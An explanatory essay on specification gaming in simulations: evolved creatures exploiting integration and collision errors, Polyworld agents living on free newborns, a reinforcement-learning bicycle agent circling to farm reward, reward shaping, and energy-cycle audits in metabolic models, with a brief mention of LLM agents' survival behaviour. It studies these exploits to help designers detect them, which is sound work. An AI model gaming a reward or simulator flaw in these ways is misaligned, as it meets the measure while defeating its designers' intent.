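Sims's swimmers got their energy from a calculation error, whereas the falling creatures used energy that existed in the simulated physics. A physics simulator advances in small time steps, and his first version used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow motion, but errors can accumulate when motion is fast. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that twitched small body parts quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

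A weight on a frictionless spring shows why speed matters. At each step, Euler's method calculates

new position = position + h × speed

new speed = speed − h × ω² × position

where h is the length of the time step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. A real weight on such a spring would keep the same total energy. Putting the two formulas into the expression for its energy gives

new energy = old energy × (1 + h²ω²)

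so every step adds some. If hω is 0.01, a hundred steps increase the energy by about 1%. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, hω is 0.1, and a hundred steps multiply the energy by about 2.7. Sims's swimmers had jointed bodies driven by neural networks, so this is only a simplified model of their case. It does show how a slow movement can look accurate while a rapid twitch produces a large gain.

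Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator where robots could gain free energy from collisions with the floor. To save computing time, the simulator chose each robot's time step based on its number of cells. Robots with many cells were assumed to be less stable and got short steps, while robots with few cells got long ones. Evolution therefore affected the accuracy of the physics by changing the size of the body.

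Robots with only a few cells evolved. With a long time step, their lowest cells could pass through the floor before the simulator detected a collision. At the next step, the simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards. The push threw the robot up, it fell back, and the repeated corrections made it vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cell moves downwards at 1 metre per second. It can sink 1 millimetre into the floor in a step of 1 millisecond, and 10 millimetres in a step of 10 milliseconds. If the corrective force acts like a spring, the energy it can return grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step makes 100 times as much available. A real springy floor would first take that energy from the cell by slowing it down. In the simulation, the cell jumps to the lower position without losing energy to the compression, then gains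 energy from the rebound.

Cheney's group increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated. The damping absorbed energy from the rebound, and the other two changes made deep penetration less likely. Lehman and colleagues do not say how much each change contributed.

Collision errors have also appeared in other simulators. Sims's jumping creatures could throw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together. *Specification Gaming Examples* also includes a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, in which creatures pushed one leg into the other and the resulting forces slid them along the ground.

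### Cases that nobody counted

Sims, Cheney, Ofria and Krcah co-authored Lehman and colleagues' collection, so they approved its descriptions of the exploits they saw. However, Sims's account appeared there 24 years after his original work. The anecdotes also include few measurements, and none of the proportion of runs that produced twitching swimmers or vibrating robots.

Before the editors chose a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, a researcher had to notice something odd, remember it, see the call for stories and think this one worth sending. Exploits that are funny or easy to explain are more likely to get through each of these stages, including the editors' selection.

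Researchers often treat an exploit as an ordinary bug and fix it without publishing it, which was one reason for making the collection. Other exploits probably go unnoticed, especially when the score looks plausible and nobody watches the creatures move. Krcah found the somersaulting poles only because he looked at the behaviour that produced a surprisingly good score.

The 90 submissions therefore cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many projects there were or how many exploits their researchers missed. Ninety submissions would be one for every ten projects if there were 900 projects, but one for every thousand if there were 90,000. Lehman and colleagues judge that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises them. Their experience gives this judgment some weight, but the judgment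 compares kinds of surprise and does not estimate how often simulations go wrong.

There is better evidence that exploits recur. Sims, Cheney's group and Code Bullet worked years apart with different physics programs, and all three saw creatures move with the help of faulty collisions. There is much less evidence for exploits of birth and death, mainly Yaeger's account of Polyworld and the quoted phrase about *Species*. Physics errors may be more common, or they may just be easier to spot. A robot sliding across the floor without taking a step looks wrong at once, while a population living on energy that was given to newborns but not deducted from their parents can look successful.

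## The arithmetic of a cycle that pays without limit

Yaeger did not publish the quantities needed to calculate how much energy a Polyworld colony could gain from free newborns. The numbers in the models below are therefore illustrative. They show when a cycle produces a net gain of energy, not how much any real colony collected.

### Eating the young

Suppose two parents produce a child, kill it at once and eat it. Let E be the child's endowment, t the energy each parent gives up at the birth, q the fraction of the endowment that the parents recover by eating the body, and a the energy they spend on mating, fighting and eating. For each child eaten, the pair gains

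G = qE − 2t − a

With E = 100, q = 0.8 and a = 10, the result depends on what the parents pay:

| Each parent pays | Recovered from the body | Paid by both parents | Activity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 10 | +70 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 35 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 10 | −30 |

In this example, the cycle stops yielding a net energy gain once each parent gives up 35 units, well short of the full endowment. But a designer who set the parent's contribution at exactly 35 would be relying on q and a, and evolution can change both. If agents wasted less of the body or used less energy on the kill, the cycle would yield a net gain again.

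Charging the whole endowment avoids this problem. If E = 2t, the formula becomes

G = −(1 − q)E − a

Since q cannot exceed 1 and a cannot be negative, G is never positive. It is zero only if the parents recover all the energy they contributed and use none in acting. Yaeger's repair has this form, because a child starts with the sum of what its parents contribute.

A pair that ate all its children would leave no descendants, however much energy it gained. The habit can spread only if the energy also supports children that survive. Suppose each parent uses 0.5 units per step to stay alive and lives for 500 steps. The pair then needs 500 units. If births are free, eating eight children provides 560 units, and any other children can grow up and breed.

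G also describes the pair as a whole, but another agent may eat the child. Suppose the parents have spent the full 100 units on the child and 4 on mating, and a neighbour spends 6 on killing and eating the newborn. The neighbour gains 74 units and the parents lose 104, a combined loss of 30. Under conservation, an individual agent can therefore still gain from cannibalism, but the energy comes from other agents, so a colony cannot live on it without energy from outside.

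### Breeding without eating

Free endowments can also support a colony that never eats anything. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 free units and uses 20 before it first mates. Each child then costs it another 20, including the mating itself and the energy it needs to stay alive until the next one. It can take part in

(100 − 20) ÷ 20 = 4

births before it starves. A child has two parents, so each pair leaves four children. If they all survive to breed, every generation is twice as large as the one before. Two founders have four children and eight grandchildren, and the tenth generation has 2,048 members. None of them has eaten.

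In general, a lineage grows without food whenever two parents leave more than two surviving young before they starve, and it holds steady if they leave exactly two. If they leave fewer, the lineage needs some food to maintain its size, though less than it would need if giving birth used the parents' energy.

Such growth is impossible if parents must supply each newborn's energy from their own. If the two founders start with 100 units each and find no food, their lineage has 200 units in total. Every agent that reaches mating age uses at least 20 on the way, and a birth adds nothing to the total. So at most ten agents, including the founders, can reach that age. Parents can have more children by giving each one less energy, but this does not raise the limit.

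This model quantifies one possible interpretation of Yaeger's corpse-removal experiment. If births were still free at that point, the colonies could have lived partly on endowments. Yaeger did not propose this interpretation.

The ready supply of mates, which Yaeger credited, would still have mattered, because it may have determined whether agents could live on their free endowments. In the example above, an agent that used 40 units of its endowment searching for partners over its life would have enough left for only two births instead of four, and its lineage would stop growing.

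### Unlimited income and limited stores

When births use no energy, a pair gains 70 units of energy from each child it eats and can then produce another. Repeating the cycle a thousand times yields 70,000 units. Mating and eating take time, which limits the energy gained per step, but the total can grow without limit as long as the simulation continues.

No agent ever holds that much energy. In Polyworld, an agent's capacity rises in a straight line with its size:

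capacity = minimum capacity + (size − minimum size) × (maximum capacity − minimum capacity) ÷ (maximum size − minimum size)

If sizes run from 1 to 5 and capacities from 200 to 1,000, an agent of size 1.8 can store 360 units. Two such agents that start with 100 units each have room for another 520 between them, and the eighth eaten child fills their stores. After that, a meal can only replace what they have used since the last one.

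The cap on the number of agents limits the population's total energy. Three hundred agents of this size can store at most 108,000 units. Yaeger's program also limited the number of food items, including those from dead bodies.

These caps limit how much energy is stored but not how much enters. A colony can burn energy for thousands of steps and still keep its stores full by replacing that energy through free births. It may even sustain traits that use a lot of energy, such as great strength. To find the loophole, the designer has to measure how much energy entered and where it came from.

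### When a corpse is worth more than the child

Paying for births is enough only if no other rule creates energy, and the minimum food value that Polyworld allowed for dead bodies could have created some. Call this minimum M, and suppose that a body yields either its own remaining energy or M, whichever is larger. If parents pay for the whole endowment and eat the child at once, their gain is

G = q × (the larger of E and M) − E − a

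When M is larger than E, the cycle is profitable if M > (E + a) ÷ q. Keeping q = 0.8 and a = 10, and setting M to 50, gives:

| Endowment, paid by the parents | Recovered from the body | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −30 |
| 40 | 40 | −10 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | +10 |
| 5 | 40 | +25 |

Parents gain more by giving less, so selection could have favored stingier parents and reopened the loophole, as far as the experimenter's limits allowed.

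This is a deduction from the stated rules. Yaeger does not report a colony that lived this way or give the minimum he used. If he set it low or at zero, the cycle would not have produced a net gain in energy.

A designer who wants every body to be worth eating can keep the minimum energy per body and still conserve energy. Each time the simulation tops up a body to that minimum, it must grow less food by the same amount of energy.

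### The bicycle that went in circles

A reward can create the same kind of cycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

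Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, and the goal lies outside the circle. The farthest point of the circle is 60 metres farther from the goal than the nearest point, so each lap earns 60 points. A straight ride to a goal 500 metres away earns 500 points. If the ride ends at the goal and reaching it earns no bonus, circling overtakes the straight ride on the ninth lap.

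Deducting one point for every metre of retreat reduces the net reward for each lap to zero. Like the charge for births, this penalizes the agent for returning to a position from which it can earn the same reward again.

Klassen uses a smaller example, with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step loses 1 point, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. A bonus of 3 points for each step forward between the four positions is meant to guide the agent. But a step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. An agent that does this forever eventually earns more than it could by going to the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back makes the round trip lose 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

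### Shaping rewards that cancel

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of it that does not change which policies are best, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9 now.

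When γ = 1, these extra rewards cancel around any loop. For a loop that visits A, B, C and D and returns to A, the sum is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(D) − Φ(C)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(D)] = 0

The agent gains each state's potential when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves. The argument works for any number of states.

This example assigns the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and compares the resulting rewards with those from a bonus that rewards only progress. The last column shows each reward multiplied by its discount, so all four values are measured from the start of the loop.

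| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.700 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.160 |
| C to D | 3 | 3 | 1.701 |
| D to A | 0 | −9 | −6.561 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With γ below 1, the total is zero here only because A has a potential of zero. A lap that starts at B totals 3 × 0.9⁴ − 3, or about −1.03. The reason the method still works appears in a general formula from *Calculus on MDPs* by Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022). Over a path of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

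γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. An agent that starts at B and keeps moving forever therefore loses exactly 3 points in total, whether it circles or goes anywhere else. Since every policy loses the same amount, their order does not change.

For γ below 1, then, the theorem guarantees that the best policies with the shaping reward are the best policies without it, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that a learning program will find a good policy. If an agent can gain by repeating a cycle under the original reward, that flaw remains, because the shaping reward preserves the original ranking of policies, including any mistakes.

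For γ = 1, the theorem needs further conditions because an endless series of rewards may have no finite sum. Klassen requires every policy to eventually reach an end state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. His own row of positions fails this requirement if every move succeeds, because an agent can go back and forth forever. The rewards still cancel around the loop, but his theorem as stated does not cover this case.

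Stopping a run early can leave a leftover term even when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the run ends after ten steps in a state with a potential of 9, that term is worth about 3.1 points. An agent could then gain points by being in a high-potential state when the run ends.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that even when the designer knows some moves are impossible, potential-based rewards are still the only additions that are always safe, provided the environment might still be one where the agent can choose between possible next states.

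A bonus of another form does not always cause trouble, however. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct bonuses without this guarantee. Such a bonus does no harm as long as it never makes a worse policy score higher than the best one. Removing any net gain from loops does not ensure this, because a bonus that the agent can collect only once may still lead it to a worse end state.

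A potential can also make rewards for intermediate goals safe. Klassen describes a grid where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order. The potential rises with the number of flags collected, and the state includes that number, so the agent cannot collect the same flag twice. If the program gave a reward for each touch of a flag but kept no record, the agent could earn unlimited reward by stepping on and off the same one.

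The comparison with Polyworld is limited because potential-based shaping protects an existing objective, and Polyworld had no written objective after its start-up phase. Conserving energy prevents the population from creating energy by going round a cycle, but it does not preserve any earlier ranking of behaviours. The repair in Polyworld was meant to change which behaviours succeeded.

### Auditing the cycles

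Designers can check their own rules by listing the repeatable cycles, adding up the gains and losses of each kind of energy or resource over one turn of each, and looking for a net gain that no declared source explains.

Biologists do something similar with computer models of metabolism, which list the chemical reactions available to a cell. In *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017) describe a cycle of three transport reactions that moves malate, sodium and protons across the cell's membrane. Counting what is outside the cell exposes the error:

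| Step | Malate outside | Sodium outside | Protons outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malate leaves with two protons | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Malate returns with sodium | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sodium leaves and one proton enters | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each turn of the cycle leaves an extra proton outside the cell. When the proton flows back in, it can drive the production of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The modelled cell can therefore make ATP without consuming any food.

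Large models have too many possible cycles to check by hand. De Martino and colleagues note in *Counting and Correcting Thermodynamically Infeasible Flux Cycles in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* (2013) that finding and removing impossible cycles in these models can be very difficult computationally. But a designer can check whether any energy-generating cycle exists without listing every cycle.

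Fritzemeier and colleagues add a drain to the model, a reaction that uses up an energy carrier such as ATP. They then shut off all nutrients and calculate the greatest possible flow through the drain. *Exploring the metabolic profile of A. baumannii for antimicrobial development* applies the same test and writes it as an optimisation problem:

maximise the flow through the drain, subject to S × v = 0

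where v lists the rates of all the reactions and S records how much of each substance every reaction makes or uses. The equation requires the cell to replace everything it uses. All exchanges with the outside are set to zero, and the other rates must stay within their limits. If the answer is positive, the model contains a cycle that creates energy.

Fritzemeier and colleagues tested fourteen energy-carrying molecules, plus protons, and found cycles that created energy from nothing in 68% of the models in three databases. The cycles appeared in 185 of 195 models in a database of automatically built models, but in only 3 of 79 in one that relied mostly on careful manual work. Most of the affected models had been usable enough to publish. Removing the cycles lowered maximum growth in 206 of the 223 models the team could repair, typically by more than a quarter.

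A result exactly at a program's cap can be a sign of an error, with only the cap keeping the value finite. In *Reconstruction of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Network for Shewanella oneidensis MR-1*, the first version of a bacterial model produced ATP at a rate of 1,000, the highest value the program allowed. After the researchers corrected the directions of 92 reactions, the rate fell to 31.3.

Finding a cycle does not always show which rule is wrong. Fritzemeier and colleagues' repair program often proposed removing the reaction that makes ATP, which stops the cycles but also prevents the cell from producing ATP through normal respiration. They had to run it again with that reaction protected. In the malate cycle, the actual mistake was the number of protons involved. The program could not correct that number, so it blocked one direction of transport instead.

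In Polyworld, a suitable total to audit is the food on the ground plus the food value of all living agents. Adding the agents' health energy would count each meal twice, because eating raises both their food value and their health energy.

| Event | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Food grows | Rises, from a declared source |
| An agent eats | Unchanged, or falls if its food-value store is full |
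| An agent moves, thinks or fights | Falls |
| An agent dies | Unchanged, but rises if the minimum for corpses exceeds its food value |
| Parents have a child for free | Rises, with no declared source |
| Parents pay from both of their stores | Unchanged |
| Parents pay only from health energy | Rises, with no declared source |
| The program inserts an agent | Rises |

A designer listing cycles could miss the one in the last row, because they would probably think of agents eating, mating and fighting, but not of the program replacing agents that die. In a start-up population at its minimum size, agents could kill and eat a newcomer, and the program would create another. This too is only a deduction from the rules, and Yaeger does not report that it happened.

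There are also far too many possible cycles for anyone to imagine them all. An agent that performs one of Polyworld's seven behaviours at each step has more than 282 million possible sequences of ten steps, even without counting what other agents do. Checking each event separately is safer than listing cycles, because if no event can raise the total without a declared source, no sequence of those events can either.

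That check still depends on a complete list of events and on code that does what the designer thinks it does. The soft robots that sank into the floor gained energy through an error in calculating collisions, which would not have appeared in a list of energy rules. A designer can look for such errors by turning off every energy source and measuring whether the total ever rises, but a test run reveals only the errors that its agents happen to trigger. No energy audit can detect a gain in something the designer never counted, such as a place under the population cap or an attribute missing from an objective.

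## Simulations in which reproduction has to be paid for

Sedentary colonies became rare in Polyworld after Yaeger made parents supply their children's energy, but he was changing other parts of the program at the same time. A cleaner test would run one world many times with this rule and many times without it, keep every other rule the same, and count how often agents ate their young. None of the simulations described here does that. Most of them make parents give up resources to reproduce in every run, so they can't show what would have evolved without that requirement. The few that compare two versions of a world usually change more than one rule.

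### An energy model switched on and off

Hoverd and Stepney come closest to a controlled comparison in *Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution*. They extended Sticky Feet, a simulated world whose creatures consist of feet joined by springs. Each creature has a heart and at least one mouth, and can eat another creature when its mouth comes close to the other's heart.

In the version with energy, creatures absorb energy from their surroundings and use it for everything they do, including sitting still. A creature that eats another gains all of its energy. A parent must have enough energy to build its child's body, and it then shares its energy equally with the child.

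In the version without energy, every activity is free, but a creature reproduces only when it eats another. More diverse populations evolved in the worlds with energy, and diversity was greatest when the energy supply was intermediate.

Hoverd and Stepney call the differences between the two versions minor and attribute the extra diversity to the energy model. But the version with the energy model also lets creatures live and breed without hunting, while the other requires them to kill before they can reproduce. That difference alone could explain the extra diversity. The comparison between energy levels is cleaner because the reproduction rule stays the same. Hoverd and Stepney did not measure how often parents ate their young in either comparison.

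### Programs that pay for every instruction

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) charged for each step of copying. Their population has 16,384 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes of machine code for a modified Z80 processor. The researchers put no replicator into the main runs, so copying has to arise from random code.

The simulation runs in rounds called epochs. At the start of each epoch, the simulator gives every program 24 units of energy and pairs it with another program. It joins the two programs into a 64-byte loop of memory that both can read and overwrite. Each program has its own processor, which starts at the program's first byte. Every instruction, even an invalid one, uses one unit of energy.

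A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. If one program holds 150 units and the other 50, the first has a three in four chance of running the next instruction. At the end of the epoch, the simulator cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population. A program has reproduced if its code now fills its partner's half.

A person can write a working replicator for this system in 11 bytes. Jha and colleagues count 11 units for copying it, which leaves 13 of the 24 units supplied in each epoch. Programs can store up to 255 units.

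They also added an instruction called STEAL. It takes a set amount of energy from the partner and gives the thief 80% of it, while the rest disappears. Suppose that a steal takes 16 units, that both programs pay for a copy, and that each steals once or not at all. The first program's energy then changes as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| First program does not steal | 24 − 11 = +13 | 24 − 11 − 16 = −3 |
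| First program steals | 24 − 11 + 12.8 = +25.8 | 24 − 11 + 12.8 − 16 = +9.8 |

The first program ends up 12.8 units better off if it steals than if it doesn't, whatever its partner does. But if both programs steal, each gains only 9.8 units, while each would gain 13 if neither stole. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The programs meet at random and remember nothing, and in standard models cooperation rarely survives a prisoner's dilemma under those conditions.

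### How much stealing survived

Stealing nevertheless fell to a low level in the main experiment, which paired programs at random. This happened at every fixed theft size the researchers tried and when programs could set the size themselves.

Their explanation begins with the energy that stealing destroys. Suppose a thief steals with each of the 11 writes it needs to copy itself. Each write then costs the pair 1 unit plus the 20% lost from the theft. If the pair has only the 48 units supplied in that epoch, the thief runs out before it finishes when

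48 < 11 × (1 + 0.2 × units per steal)

which is true for thefts above about 16.8 units. At 16 units per steal, a copy uses 46.2 units and just succeeds. At 32 it would need 81.4.

An experiment without mutations fits this limit. The researchers put replicators into 1% of a random population and the STEAL instruction into an independently chosen 1%. Thieves remained a minority throughout, and stealing dropped sharply when the amount taken per theft rose from 16 to 32 units.

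The results of a larger experiment do not fit the formula. Jha and colleagues combined six theft sizes with four efficiencies, from 25% to 95%, and ran each combination ten times. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte so that it could evolve more easily. The second row gives the average share of thieves. The last row gives the value of their formula at each efficiency.

| Units per steal | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
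|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thieves | 11.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% | 7.5% | 22.6% | 30.0% |
| Efficiencies at which thieves should starve | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Thieves were scarcer at 4 units, where the formula predicts that none should starve, than at 16, 32 or 64. The formula is a poor guide to these runs because it assumes a theft with every write and no stored energy, whereas a real program can steal once and then use stored energy. Efficiency by itself made little difference either. The average share of thieves was 21% when they kept 25% of what they took and 20% when they kept 95%. The amount a thief gained per steal correlated only weakly with the share of thieves (r = 0.14), accounting for about 2% of the variation.

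The researchers therefore looked at when reproduction takes place. In a simplified model, 1,000 agents meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. One agent then replaces the other's strategy with its own, and its chance of doing so equals its share of the pair's energy. Defectors take over if the model calculates that chance after the encounter, because they can use the energy they have just gained, but cooperators take over if it uses the energy the agents held beforehand. When the timing rule could also evolve, cooperation won unless mutual defection added energy to the pair, and even then many cooperators survived.

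Copying requires no resources in this model. The model supports the argument about timing, but it also shows that restraint can evolve without such a requirement. The low level of stealing in the full simulation is therefore only weak evidence that making reproduction use resources reduces stealing.

Pairing programs only with their neighbours on a grid had a clearer effect. When every program received the same energy, stealing stayed low whether pairing was random or local, but local pairing produced more complex code and more closely related programs. When the energy supply varied from place to place, randomly paired populations remained simple and had little energy, while locally paired populations kept far more. Efficient replicators that arose in energy-rich areas of the locally paired populations later spread into energy-poor ones.

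### Who pays for the copy

"Cooperation" has a narrow meaning in this system. A program that never steals still reproduces by destroying its partner's code, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. It spends its own energy on copying, but its offspring's starting energy comes from the partner. In their formal description of the rules, the new copy inherits whatever energy the overwritten program had left, which originally came from a declared source.

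Stealing can therefore harm the thief's own offspring. Suppose two programs hold 100 units each, and one is about to overwrite the other with a copy of itself. If it first steals 16 units, it gains 12.8 and its future copy starts with 16 fewer. Together they lose 3.2 units in the transfer and 1 more to run the instruction. The theft also raises the thief's chance of running the next instruction from 50% to about 57%, which helps if its partner is also trying to reproduce. The harm to offspring is a deduction from the rules. The researchers describe unstolen energy as a benefit to the partner.

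Another experiment disabled stealing and charged each instruction to the program that owned the memory in use, instead of the program that ran the instruction. Programs then evolved that moved into their partner's half of the loop and wrote back to their own half from there, so that the partner was charged for the copying. Tierra's parasites also used a neighbour's code, but they spent their own processor time on it. The new behaviour rarely lasted except under local pairing, where programs kept meeting the same neighbours.

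In a further experiment, the researchers added an instruction for sharing energy without loss and cut off the regular supply to any program with more than 128 units. They designed this limit so that programs could get round it by sharing. A program with 140 units can give 16 to its partner, which leaves it with 124, then receive the supply of 24 and take the 16 back. It ends with 164, ignoring the energy used to run the instructions. The program can repeatedly gain energy this way, but the extra energy comes from a declared source.

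With transfers fixed at 16 units and the richer program always running first, sharing spread through the population when the owner of the memory was charged. When the acting program was charged instead, a large part of the population evolved to steal, so this kind of system does not always suppress stealing.

Jha and colleagues had each write use one unit of energy in all their experiments, so they did not test what happens as copying takes less energy. They chose the supply of 24 units after trying values from 12 to 64. With too little energy, programs starved before they could reproduce, and with too much, they did not need social behaviour.

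In one set of runs, programs could earn extra energy by solving addition problems, and they received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold gave them more free energy, and they solved fewer problems.

### Conserving matter in Flow-Lenia

Lenia is a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid holds an amount of matter between 0 and 1. At every step, a rule looks at the surrounding cells, calculates a growth value between −1 and 1, and adds a small fraction of it:

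new amount = old amount + step size × growth

The program then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Growth in one cell takes nothing from the others, so matter can appear and vanish freely. Many patterns die out or spread across the whole grid.

Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, made the system conserve matter. They kept the growth calculation but used it to set a direction. Matter flows towards cells with a high value and away from crowded ones. The update becomes

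new amount in cell x = sum over all cells y of (amount in y × share of y's matter that moves to x)

The shares of matter that each cell keeps and sends out add up to 1, so the total amount of matter cannot change. If a cell with 0.8 units sends a quarter of its matter to a neighbour, the neighbour gains 0.2 and the first cell keeps 0.6.

The researchers ran the same 105 random sets of rule settings in both systems. Most patterns in Lenia vanished or exploded, while most in Flow-Lenia stayed compact. They then used an evolutionary search to look for patterns that moved quickly in one direction. The search found compact, travelling creatures in Flow-Lenia but only exploding patterns in Lenia. Flow-Lenia both conserves matter and replaces growth with movement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conservation. Still, the patterns that exploded in Lenia did so by creating matter, which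 no setting of Flow-Lenia's rule allows.

Flow-Lenia can also run without an explicit goal. Matter then carries some of the settings that control its movement, and these act like genes. When matter from two creatures enters the same cell, one creature's settings take over, usually those that arrive with more matter. Because the basic version conserves matter, a creature can grow only by converting the matter of others in this way.

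Plantec and colleagues compared this basic version with two others. In one, creatures constantly lose matter and have to replace it by finding food. In the other, the program removes matter from random places and adds new creatures in one corner. They expected both changes to increase evolutionary activity, a measure that rises when genetic settings spread and persist.

At first the results seemed to agree, but the activity measure counts matter, and the total amount of matter was no longer constant in the two new versions. Dividing activity by that total reversed the order, with the basic version highest on average, although the version with food had roughly caught up by the end of the runs. As an example of such a reversal, a world with 1,000 units of matter and an activity of 500 would score lower than one with 3,000 units and an activity of 900, but it would have more activity per unit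 (0.5 against 0.3).

A similar problem would affect a comparison of free births with births that use the parent's energy, because free births also raise the total energy. An experimenter would have to count cannibalism per agent or per death, or reduce the food supply to offset the added energy. Flow-Lenia's experiments do not make this comparison, because creatures cannot create matter by reproducing in any of its versions.

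### Parents that fund their young

In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev used agents they describe as simpler relatives of Polyworld's. The agents live in a row of 900 cells, where they rest, move, jump, eat grass and mate. If resting takes 1 unit of energy, an attempt to mate takes 20, and the parents give their child a further 1,000, which is all the energy it starts with. A portion of grass provides 200 units, so a newborn's starting energy equals five portions.

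All agents began with an instinct to mate with any neighbour they saw. In some populations, the agents' neural networks also received signals that depended on the agent's energy. These agents evolved to seek partners when their energy was high and to suppress mating when it was low. Populations with the signals survived at a moderate level of food, while those without them died out.

The energy a parent gives its child plausibly explains this restraint, because a hungry agent that gives away several meals' worth may starve. But the experiment varied the signals and the food supply, not the amount of energy given, so it did not test this explanation. Its agents also cannot attack or eat one another, so it provides no evidence about cannibalism.

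In Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek's *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents eat one unit of food per step and can have young between the ages of 5 and 40. In the version with single parents, an agent must hold more than 20 units to reproduce, and it gives 10 of them to the child. An agent that kills another receives half of its victim's food, so a parent that killed its newborn would recover at most 5 of the 10 units it gave.

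Cannibalism still developed, but in the other direction. Old, infertile agents let younger relatives eat them without fighting back. Agents die soon after the age of 50, and their food is lost unless another agent kills them. An agent of 46 with 20 units of food, for example, will eat only about 4 or 5 more before it dies, and the rest will go to waste. If a young relative kills it now, the family keeps 10. Although parents had to give up food for births, cannibalism still benefited families when it saved food that would otherwise have been lost.

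Both natural selection and a learning algorithm shaped these agents. The algorithm rewarded each agent for the number of living agents that carried its genes, including those alive after its death. Under this reward, violence within families first rose as births brought relatives into contact, then fell once agents learned to recognise their kin.

A second version required two parents, each of which gave the child 5 units. Abrantes and colleagues observed that fertile agents seemed to find mates by travelling to one part of the map. Agents can therefore gather to mate even when each birth takes units from the parents, as Yaeger's explanation of his colonies would suggest. However, these agents travelled to the meeting place instead of spending their lives there.

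Newer simulations use language models as agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a grid where staying still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2 and reproducing uses 150. The models receive no instruction to survive. A birth conserves energy only if the newborn receives exactly what the parent loses. If it started with 200 units, each birth would still add 50 to the world.

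### Animals that eat their own young

Filial cannibalism, the eating of one's own eggs or young, occurs in many kinds of animals and is especially well known in fish whose males guard the brood. *You eat what you are*, a study of one such fish, notes that parents may already have invested in building nests, producing yolk and guarding eggs. Eating the young recovers part of this investment but cannot return more than the parent and offspring have taken in.

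Eating a brood can still increase the number of a parent's surviving offspring. Suppose a parent has put 100 units of energy into a brood and would recover 60 by eating it. Producing and eating the brood loses 40 units overall, but once the eggs exist, the 100 units have already been used. If the brood would probably produce one survivor, while 60 units would help the parent raise two young later, eating the brood leaves more descendants. The same comparison applies in a simulation where births use the parent's energy, so eating an existing child may still leave the parent with more descendants.

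Whether a mother benefits from eating her offspring is easiest to judge when the young have no chance of surviving. A survey of cannibalism in snakes, *Occurrence and evolution of cannibal behaviour in extant snakes*, found 14 records of mothers eating offspring in the boa family, more than in any other family. Female snakes are known to pick out undeveloped eggs and stillborn young to eat. The meal helps the mother recover from pregnancy, and removing the dead may protect the surviving young from disease and predators. Some mothers also ate healthy young, which the survey suggests may be a response to the stress of captivity.

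Evidence of recovered energy can be indirect. In *Mother and offspring fitness in an insect with maternal care*, researchers weighed earwig mothers after they laid their eggs and again when the eggs hatched. The mothers had no food in between, but 27 of them, about a third, gained weight. The researchers inferred that at least some had eaten a few of their eggs.

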